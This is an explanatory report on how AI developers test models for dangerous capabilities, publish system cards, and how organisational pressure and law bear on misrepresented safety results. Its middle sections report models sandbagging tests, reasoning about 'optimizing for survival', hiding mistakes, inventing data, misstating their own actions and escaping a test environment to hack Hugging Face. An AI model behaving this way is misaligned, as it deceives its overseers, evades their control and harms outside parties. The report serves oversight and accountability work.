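# Organisational conditions that allow safety testing to be misrepresented at AI developers

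## How AI developers test models for safety and report the results

Companies that build large AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test each new model for dangerous abilities before they release it. A safety evaluation tests what harm a model can do or help with, or how well its safeguards hold. In one test, researchers measure how much a model can help someone with basic training make a known chemical weapon. In another, hired attackers try to get the model to comply with requests it normally refuses. The companies then publish a summary of the results. Much of this work is done in-house, as Business Standard reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, so the company that built the model usually also picks the test, runs it, interprets the score and decides whether to release the model. Outside readers therefore rely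 on a series of people inside the company, any of whom can pass on false information, by mistake or on purpose.

A safety framework is a set of rules, published by a developer before testing, on which test results require which safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Both set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires more safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. OpenAI's thresholds are named High and Critical. A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown flaws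 in secure systems or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

These rules are less strict than they appear. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The researchers say low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

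After testing a model, a developer publishes a system card with it, which reports the model's tests and safeguards. A typical one is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026 and more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted customers and has fewer. Anthropic released version 5.2 of both in November, with the same split. One test in the September card, on covert influence campaigns, shows every step from choosing a task to publishing a sentence about the result.

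Developers divide the work roughly as follows, though the details differ between companies and outsiders know least about the middle rows.

| Step | Who normally acts | Record left | Who outside that team can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of test | Evaluation team | Test plan and tasks | Other safety staff; the public gets a description |
| Elicitation | Evaluation engineers | Prompts, tool settings, model version | Few people; the public gets a short account |
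| Runs | Evaluation engineers, sometimes outside testers | Transcripts and logs | Staff with access; outside testers see their own runs |
| Scoring | Automated graders or human experts | Scores and marking rules | Internal reviewers; the public gets totals |
| Interpretation | Senior safety staff | Written judgement against the threshold | Executives, some outside reviewers; the public gets the conclusion |
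| Internal report | Safety staff | Risk report or launch summary | Executives and board; sometimes regulators, or the public in redacted form |
| Release decision | Executives or a committee | Minutes or sign-off | Seldom anyone outside the company |
| System card | Staff from several teams | Published text and any change log | Everyone |

### From the choice of a test to a score

An evaluation team starts with a way a model could do harm and looks for a task that can stand in for it. In Anthropic's influence test, the model must plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. For biology, the company combines automated tests with trials in which people work alongside the model. OpenAI groups its tests by the decision they inform. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, has separate sections for tests of High biological ability, tests of Critical biological ability,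 and "additional informational assessments". Judging by that label, a worrying score in the last group would not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold.

The team then has to elicit the ability, which means using prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training to bring out the model's full ability in a test. If a model refuses to plan a propaganda campaign, testers learn little about how well it could plan one, so Anthropic ran the influence test on a "helpful-only" variant of Mythos 5.1, a version with reduced safety training. Throughout the card, Anthropic tested Mythos to measure the model's underlying ability and Fable to see what ordinary users would meet. Weak elicitation produces a low score, which on a dangerous task can be mistaken for evidence of safety. Testers therefore often describe their results as a floor, or minimum estimate, of a model's ability. The UK AI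 Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, did so in November for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, as reported in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so engineers repeat tests. AISI gave GPT-6.2 Astra 12 attempts at breaking into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that no model released in 2026 was expected to breach. The model succeeded every time, once in 5 hours and 18 minutes. Such runs produce transcripts of everything the model wrote and did. These transcripts are the closest thing the field has to raw data, but the public rarely sees more than extracts.

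Even a complete transcript can mislead an honest tester if the model behaves differently in tests than in real use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 produced text expressing suspicion of an evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic conceded this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

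Developers score test transcripts to turn them into numbers. A program can score clear-cut results, such as whether the model reached a protected file, but open-ended work needs human graders. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had experts use the model on two scientific tasks, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths, and had graders mark their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results from the card. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Yet the graders thought that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the slightly older Claude Opus 5.5, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without it. The feasibility scores make the model look weak and the other results make it look strong, so someone has to judge what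 they mean overall.

### From a score to a release

Developers interpret a test score by comparing it with a threshold. In the influence test, the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic nevertheless classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top for it to distinguish between them, and because it measured success against simulated people. Both are ordinary reasons to distrust a score, but they could bias it in opposite directions. A saturated test can hide how much further a model's ability goes, whereas simulated targets may be easier to sway than real ones. The second limitation existed before the first run, since the team had built the test around simulated targets. Outsiders can dispute Anthropic's judgement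 only because it put both the score and its reasons in the card's executive summary.

The biological assessment was firmer but still a judgement. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, a view it held "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later it settled the same question for Claude Opus 5.5 largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 argued that the two models differed only modestly and that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 before. thezvi agreed with the decision to keep Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 as well, but asked what higher score would have changed it. A reader who doesn't know the answer cannot check the conclusion against the score.

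A developer can also reach its judgement in stages. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, and stressed that this assessment was preliminary. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, OpenAI reported that it had determined that the model met the threshold.

The judgement then goes into an internal report for decision-makers. Anthropic writes periodic Risk Reports and publishes them with redactions. Its August 2026 report explains that the company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" rather than "very low" because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. A few outsiders see more than the redacted text. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues,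 2026) describes how Anthropic shared existing internal documents with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and answered METR's questions about an earlier report on sabotage risk.

A release gate is a decision point a model must pass before it goes into internal use or out to customers. Internal use needs a gate because a developer's own staff may give a model access to code and computing systems months before any customer uses it. OpenAI introduced such a gate for Astra in the summer of 2026. Models of that class had to pass "blocking" alignment evaluations, and then a period of restricted use, before most staff could use them as coding agents. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model had misstated what it had done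 in some tests, and quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". At Anthropic, outside testers' findings inform the launch decision. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks leave unclear who makes the final decision and who can veto it.

The developer publishes a system card with the release, reducing all this material to a few paragraphs per test. The influence test takes up one sentence of the executive summary and a short section further on. Developers can still change the card after publication, and OpenAI logged six changes to the GPT-6 Astra card in its first four weeks. One corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because staff had misconfigured the original runs. Another removed a chart that OpenAI considered confusing. Readers can see from the log that the figures changed and why. But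 the wrong HealthBench figures had stood for 19 days, and nobody outside the company could easily have spotted the misconfiguration from the card.

### Who relies on the report, and why few can repeat the test

Executives read the internal report when deciding whether to release a model. Board members, who oversee the executives, usually get an even shorter version. Regulators compare the published card with the framework and the law. Stelling and colleagues point out that customers who build products on a model take over some of its operational and legal risk. Investors want to know their exposure. The public mostly learns of the results through journalists and campaign groups.

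Almost none of these readers can run the test again. A bank's security staff, for example, might want to check a cyber result for Fable 5.2. When Fable's safeguards block a request to write an exploit, Anthropic serves an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8, so the bank would partly be scoring the wrong model. The bank could apply for access to Mythos, which Anthropic offers to organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Even then, it would not have the helpful-only variant, a version without harmlessness training, that is used to produce results like that of the influence test. Anthropic makes such versions available to the external evaluators it engages.

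The median run on Zero Energy cost only $168, but outsiders who want to run the test lack the simulated network, which took AISI five months to build, and a copy of GPT-6.2 Astra without the public version's guardrails.

Developers also have defensible reasons for withholding details. Writing about models that companies use internally, Charnock and colleagues accept that full disclosure could expose business secrets to competitors or help attackers evade safeguards. They propose summaries for the public and fuller details for regulators and trusted third parties. The drawback is that the public then has to trust the third parties too, or at least the access they are given.

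When outsiders get access to a model, their results don't always match the developer's. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed little biological progress over GPT-6 Astra, with a slight decline on the tests for the High level. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that the outside firm Sequitur Research found large improvements, while another, SecureBio, found gains on some measures and losses on others. Different tests could explain the gap without any misreporting. Still, a reader with only OpenAI's in-house figures would have formed a different impression of the model, and the outside results appeared beside those figures because OpenAI chose to publish them.

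### Legal duties to publish

Developers at first published frameworks and system cards voluntarily. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, now requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers internal use, and to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model. They also send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation.

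The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Providers can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signatories supply their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, so much of this material reaches a regulator but not the public. In its September card, Anthropic named both the Californian act and the European code as regimes it has to satisfy.

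New York's RAISE Act, the third such law, is not yet in force as of December 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Besides requiring publication, California's act forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

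## What counts as misrepresenting a safety test

Misrepresentation is a statement or omission that gives its audience a materially false picture of what a developer tested, how, or with what result. Its author must know the picture is false or disregard whether it is true, and someone must rely on it. For example, a wrong score in a system card can come from a lie, a software bug or a model that hid its ability from the testers. The lie is misrepresentation but the bug isn't, even though readers see the same score.

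Omissions count as misrepresentation because accurate numbers can still mislead. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), one chart compares how well several models answer questions about the hands-on knowledge behind biological weapons. GPT-5.2-thinking appears less capable than it is because it refused 30% of the questions or deliberately limited its answers. OpenAI explains this beside the chart and adds that it counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that it doesn't mistake caution for inability. Without the explanation, readers would have underestimated the model even though every number was accurate.

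A falsehood is material if it could change what a reader decides. In February 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as High because it could not rule that level out, but that it had no definitive evidence the model reached it. Whether this difference is material depends on the reader. A regulator would expect the same safeguards either way, but a company buying a tool to find flaws in its own software might pay more if it believed the model had reached High.

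State of mind is the hardest part to prove. Someone who knows the true score and writes down another is lying. Someone who has good reason to doubt a result but vouches for it without checking shows disregard for the truth. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a multistate letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts elsewhere allege that OpenAI failed to confirm that the environment was isolated. If so, anyone who had called it isolated was wrong, but they may have been careless rather than dishonest, depending largely on what warnings they had received. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI responded that the attack showed capable agents could now work around technical controls,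 and promised more isolated test environments.

An engineer who gives a false score to the executives deciding on a release has misrepresented the test, even if the public never hears of it. A company has no state of mind of its own, so it can publish a falsehood that the employee who typed it believed.

### Errors, secrets, broken promises and deceptive models

The wrong HealthBench scores in the GPT-6 Astra system card look like an honest mistake, since nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew they were wrong. If an employee had noticed the error soon after publication and kept quiet, the silence would have been misrepresentation from then on.

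A weak test is not misrepresentation either, so long as the developer describes it accurately. OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on only 34 of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications, because of technical problems. Red teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, checked one of the model's safeguards using earlier models. OpenAI reported both limitations, so readers can give the results less weight.

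Experts can also disagree about what an honest result means. GPT-5.3-Codex passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests, yet solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, the security firm Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. One specialist could call the model highly capable and another could doubt it without either misrepresenting the results, provided neither hid the result that counted against their view.

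California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, added by SB 53, allows a developer to redact its safety documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can then see that something is missing. A developer misrepresents a test if it deletes a bad result and rewrites the surrounding text to hide the gap.

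A developer that skips a safety test it promised to run has broken its promise. It has also misrepresented the test if it reports having run it, or if it never meant to keep the promise. Under SB 53, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists making a false statement and failing to follow one's own framework as separate grounds for a penalty.

A model can also deceive its testers even when no person misreports the results. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on purpose (sandbagged) when answering questions on subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases it wrote in its reasoning about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes six further incidents from training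 and testing, which OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, added instructions during training to hide mistakes and invent missing data. Another model couldn't find the earnings figures it was looking for, so it made them up and presented them as coming from a legitimate source, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*.

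OpenAI's staff published these findings, so they did not misrepresent the tests. They would have done so if they had known of the sandbagging and still reported the biology scores as the model's full ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for a test method that overcomes sandbagging, or a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. As the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains, SB 53 also requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. They do not have to report deception during a test designed to provoke it.

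### Five forms of misrepresentation

The examples in this table assume that a framework requires more safeguards once a model solves 20 of 40 simulated break-ins, and that a new model solves 22 when engineers test it properly.

| Form | Example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated result | An engineer records 18 successes instead of 22 | Transcripts and logs |
| Selective reporting | The team tries three set-ups, gets 22, 21 and 17, and reports only the 17 | A full list of runs, including unpublished ones |
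| Misdescribed method | The team switches off the model's hacking tools, gets 17, and writes that the model had them | Tool settings for each run |
| Overstated conclusion | Testers make little effort at elicitation, get 18, and write that the model "cannot" break into networks | The score and an honest account of the method |
| False statement about review | A manager tells executives that outside experts approved the result, or that the framework required no review, knowing otherwise | The experts' records, or the framework |

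Fabrication may be the easiest kind of misrepresentation to catch for someone with access to the logs, because the culprit has to forge those too. Selective reporting doesn't have to leave any false record. All three scores are genuine, and a checker who receives only the transcripts behind the 17 will find nothing wrong. A developer can do the same on a public leaderboard by entering many versions of a model and publicising the best.

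Small details of method can change what a number means. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 simulated network attack scenarios, or 80%, but OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. Someone who reported that the model succeeded in 80% of attempts would misstate what the 80% measures.

It is harder to tell an overstated conclusion from one that a reader merely disputes. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Its red teamers had found six complete universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a safeguard across a range of harmful requests, and AISI had developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI published the jailbreaks in the same document as its conclusion and gave its reasons, including that its monitoring could still catch a user who got through. A sceptic may well think the conclusion too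 generous, but it would look far worse if OpenAI had left the jailbreaks out.

A false statement about review can be as little as one spoken sentence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, has testified under oath about an alleged example.

In some cases, whether a person has misrepresented a test depends on what they knew. Suppose an engineer reports 22 successes, a manager changes the figure to 18, and an executive who trusts the manager approves the system card. The manager has misrepresented the test but the executive hasn't, even though the company has now published a false statement. If the engineer had warned the executive that the figure looked wrong, and the executive had approved the card without asking about it, the executive would have shown disregard for the truth.

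Timing also matters when a team discards test runs. A team that decides in advance to discard any run in which the network crashes, and discloses that rule, is cleaning its data. It is misreporting the test if it looks at the scores first, discards the five most alarming runs and then blames the network. A developer that promised outside testing might also write that testing "is continuing" when the outside firm is late. That statement is true, though the developer may have broken its promise, but it would be a lie if the developer had never hired a firm.

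Finally, a developer may interpret its own framework as allowing it to skip a safeguard, and announce that interpretation when it releases the model. This is roughly what happened with GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that the company treated as High for cybersecurity. The framework's table row for High cyber ability lists the safeguards OpenAI must have. One entry requires, without further condition, safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means that the model acts against its developer's wishes, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems.

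In the column describing the risk, OpenAI warns that a model able to bypass its controls could undermine the company's handling of every other risk, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. It admitted that it lacked robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which was not in real time, would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it sets out how well its safeguards work.

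Within days The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers the dispute. The group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. It said OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored the bill, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

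OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had gone through the full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy on the substitute tests. The spokesperson said internal experts had confirmed this, including the Safety Advisory Group, the committee of OpenAI leaders that oversees the framework.

The Midas Project has the better case on the wording. The safeguard entry is unconditional, and OpenAI elsewhere lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims it can make to show that a misaligned model would be safe. Low autonomy therefore looks like a claim to support in a Safeguards Report rather than a reason to skip the report. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary that predates the dispute, also says that High cyber ability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale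 internal use. In OpenAI's favour, another table in the framework lists a misalignment report as a possible response to long-range autonomy in a model that is High in any category, which supports its claim that it had linked the two from the start.

The evidence on autonomy is thinner than OpenAI's reply suggests. OpenAI wrote that the model's results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI assumed the model had High cyber ability because it couldn't rule it out, but proceeded as though the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it couldn't reliably measure. OpenAI could answer that the model had passed all three of its cyber tests, whereas the substitute measures of autonomy had shown nothing alarming.

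The case that OpenAI misrepresented its safety testing is weaker than the case that it broke a commitment, because it published its reading of the rule and the weakness of its autonomy tests in the same document as the results. OpenAI's most disputable claim is that it always intended this reading. If internal messages from before the release showed staff treating the safeguard as unconditional, OpenAI would have falsely stated that a required safeguard was unnecessary, but no such messages are public.

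In February, the office of California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, would neither confirm nor deny to Nolan that it was investigating OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. In September, Bonta announced a formal investigation, but of the Hugging Face attack, and he then subpoenaed OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

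Bonta sued on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, and that its safety promises were deceptive because it knew its models disobeyed instructions and tried to deceive monitors. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. The Los Angeles Times reported that the suit relied on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Press accounts of the suit don't connect it with the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint.

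### What the law forbids

SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both "made in good faith" and reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believes an unreasonable claim can therefore break the law without misrepresenting anything in the sense used here. A court applying the exception to GPT-5.3-Codex would have to ask whether OpenAI's reading of its framework was reasonable as well as sincere. It might also ask whether the "clarification" was a material change, since a large developer must publish a materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

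The ban is narrow in other respects. Catastrophic risk means incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, so a false score on a test of everyday medical answers would probably fall outside it. The ban applies to statements by developers, so it may not cover an engineer who lies to a manager. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Legislators also weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The amendments also made the summaries of internal-use risk that developers send the state confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with the company's public statements.

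The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in the required safety documents. A prosecutor would have had to prove knowledge, which California's SB 53 does not require. New York later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law.

Consumer law is broader. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, and under the agency's policy a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The FTC need not prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, but did not confirm any violation.

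States have similar laws. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging that the company had used deceptive practices to launch ChatGPT and disregarded safety warnings, according to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The Associated Press reported that OpenAI, responding to a group of state lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT's users, said it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model.

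Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, protects investors by forbidding false statements of material fact, and omissions that make other statements misleading, in connection with buying or selling securities. It requires intent or, in most courts, recklessness, so it is close to the definition of misrepresentation used here. The rule covers listed companies such as Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as private share sales, through which OpenAI and Anthropic have raised billions. One false cyber score might not be material to an investor in Alphabet, because of its vast advertising business, but could be material to someone investing in a company whose value rests on its latest model.

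### The public record on fabrication

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly established that staff at a leading AI developer fabricated a safety result. OpenAI's disclosures about invented data concern its models rather than its staff. The Midas Project alleged a broken commitment but did not accuse anyone of making up a score. The claims by California and Florida remain allegations, and Murati's sworn testimony is one person's account.

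This is only weak evidence that fabrication doesn't happen. Few outsiders can check a result, so a careful forgery could go unnoticed for a long time. Even a state government starts with little more than what the company has published. The Florida Attorney General's complaint alleges OpenAI's public statements from personal knowledge and everything else "upon information and belief".

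## Why staff and managers may want a favourable result

Fraud investigators often use the fraud triangle of pressure, opportunity and rationalisation to explain why a trusted employee cheats. It grew out of the American criminologist Donald Cressey's interviews with imprisoned embezzlers around 1950. Typically, they had a money problem they felt unable to share, saw that they could solve it by abusing their position, and justified the theft to themselves, for example by saying they were only borrowing. In a safety evaluation, the pressure might be a launch on Monday, the opportunity sole control of the logs, and the rationalisation a belief that the model is harmless whatever its score.

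Cressey interviewed only convicted offenders, so he couldn't tell how many people with the same problems and opportunities had stayed honest. His embezzlers also stole from their employers, whereas a tester who plays down a result helps the employer, at least until someone finds out. The fraud triangle describes one person's mind, but a misleading system card can result from small choices by a dozen people. The triangle is more useful as a list of things to look for than as a way to predict who will cheat. Opportunity depends mostly on testing procedures, while pressure and rationalisation depend more on what the people around a tester want and believe.

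Staff and managers usually want a result that lets the launch go ahead without extra safeguards. That means a low score on a test of dangerous ability, or a high score on a test of safeguards. But a company that sells a tool for finding security flaws, for example, may be glad to advertise the tool's hacking ability.

### How pressure reaches the person writing up a test

Executives set a launch date, and engineers, marketers and sales staff plan around it. The evaluation team needs a nearly finished model, so it works near the end of the schedule and loses days if training overruns. Suppose the model then succeeds at 22 tasks on a test of dangerous capabilities with a threshold of 20. Someone has to tell the executives that the model needs more safeguards or a later launch. If it succeeds at 18, nobody has to give them bad news. A tired engineer therefore has a reason to recheck a score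 of 22 for bugs but accept an 18 without checking. Each correction may be honest, but the remaining errors will mostly be ones that make the model look safe.

Competition can tighten the schedule and lead a company to relax its safety requirements. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* described OpenAI researchers setting a model to work on a famous mathematical problem after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already solved it. Although this was not a safety test, it shows that even a rumour about a rival can redirect work. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, on conditions that include announcing the change publicly. A tester who knows that the requirements can be relaxed may find it harder to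 insist on them.

Staff and managers may also have a financial reason to want a favourable result. OpenAI filed for a share listing in June 2026, and Anthropic was preparing one (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). The Hindustan Times article put the possible value of the two companies in the trillions of dollars. Staff at such companies receive much of their pay in shares, which often made up the vast majority of a departing employee's total compensation at OpenAI in 2024. A tester with $3 million in shares would lose $300,000 if the price fell by 10%.

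Still, a single test rarely changes a company's value that much, and a hidden danger discovered after the listing could cost shareholders far more than a delay. Not everyone puts money first, either. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, posted that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. Saying so is easy, but it would be odd to assume that people who chose safety work care only about their shares. The financial incentive is probably stronger for senior managers, who usually hold more shares and have more say over the listing date.

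Safety staff may also fear for their team's standing, though this is harder to measure. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, a fifth of the company's computing power. The team never received it, according to unnamed sources in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). The company later redistributed the team's work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of highly advanced AI remained, and that the others had left through "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated exit. A safety team that has seen this may hesitate to become known for blocking launches. However, a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which runs the tests for catastrophic risk, said in 2024 that the team had the full support of top executives.

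Individuals can also fear for their own positions. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that they accused the company of punishing them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers, and warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. OpenAI denied this and said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Whichever account is right, colleagues will be more careful about what they write down if they believe the researchers.

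Even people who worry about a launch can have a principled reason to keep quiet. Jeremie Harris, who interviewed AI developers' staff for a report commissioned by the US State Department, said many feared they would lose their influence over later decisions if they went public (quoted in Perrigo, 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*). The same reasoning could lead someone to soften a sentence in an internal report and save the argument for a more dangerous model.

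### What staff have said about launch pressure

The best-supported account concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the tests, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, told The Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressed to hurry through the new tests to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. Before testing began, the company had already invited staff to a launch party.

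A representative of the preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed much of this. He had realised in April that time would be short. He spoke to company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and they agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the weeks before the launch, the team rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. The team ran the evaluations in one week. The representative said this was enough time, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it".

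OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", although the launch had been stressful for staff. She said OpenAI had carried out extensive internal and external tests, held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

Both sides therefore agree about the week and the pressure, but disagree about whether these made the tests worse. Nobody in the article alleges a false score. The fallback plan also made an alarming result easier to report, because the launch could have gone ahead with the older version, but it couldn't give the testers more time for elicitation.

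The next strongest account, from September 2026, is DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. It reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees sent their warning months before the Hugging Face attack and said no extra security followed.

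The Times had seen messages containing the employees' warnings, so its account of them doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But the article doesn't quote the executives' reply, so readers can't judge its tone or what else it covered. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took any security concern seriously, had internal channels for raising safety issues and had slowed some of its development. The Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. But OpenAI's own technical report supports the general account. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company acknowledged in the report that it had missed warning signs before the breach.

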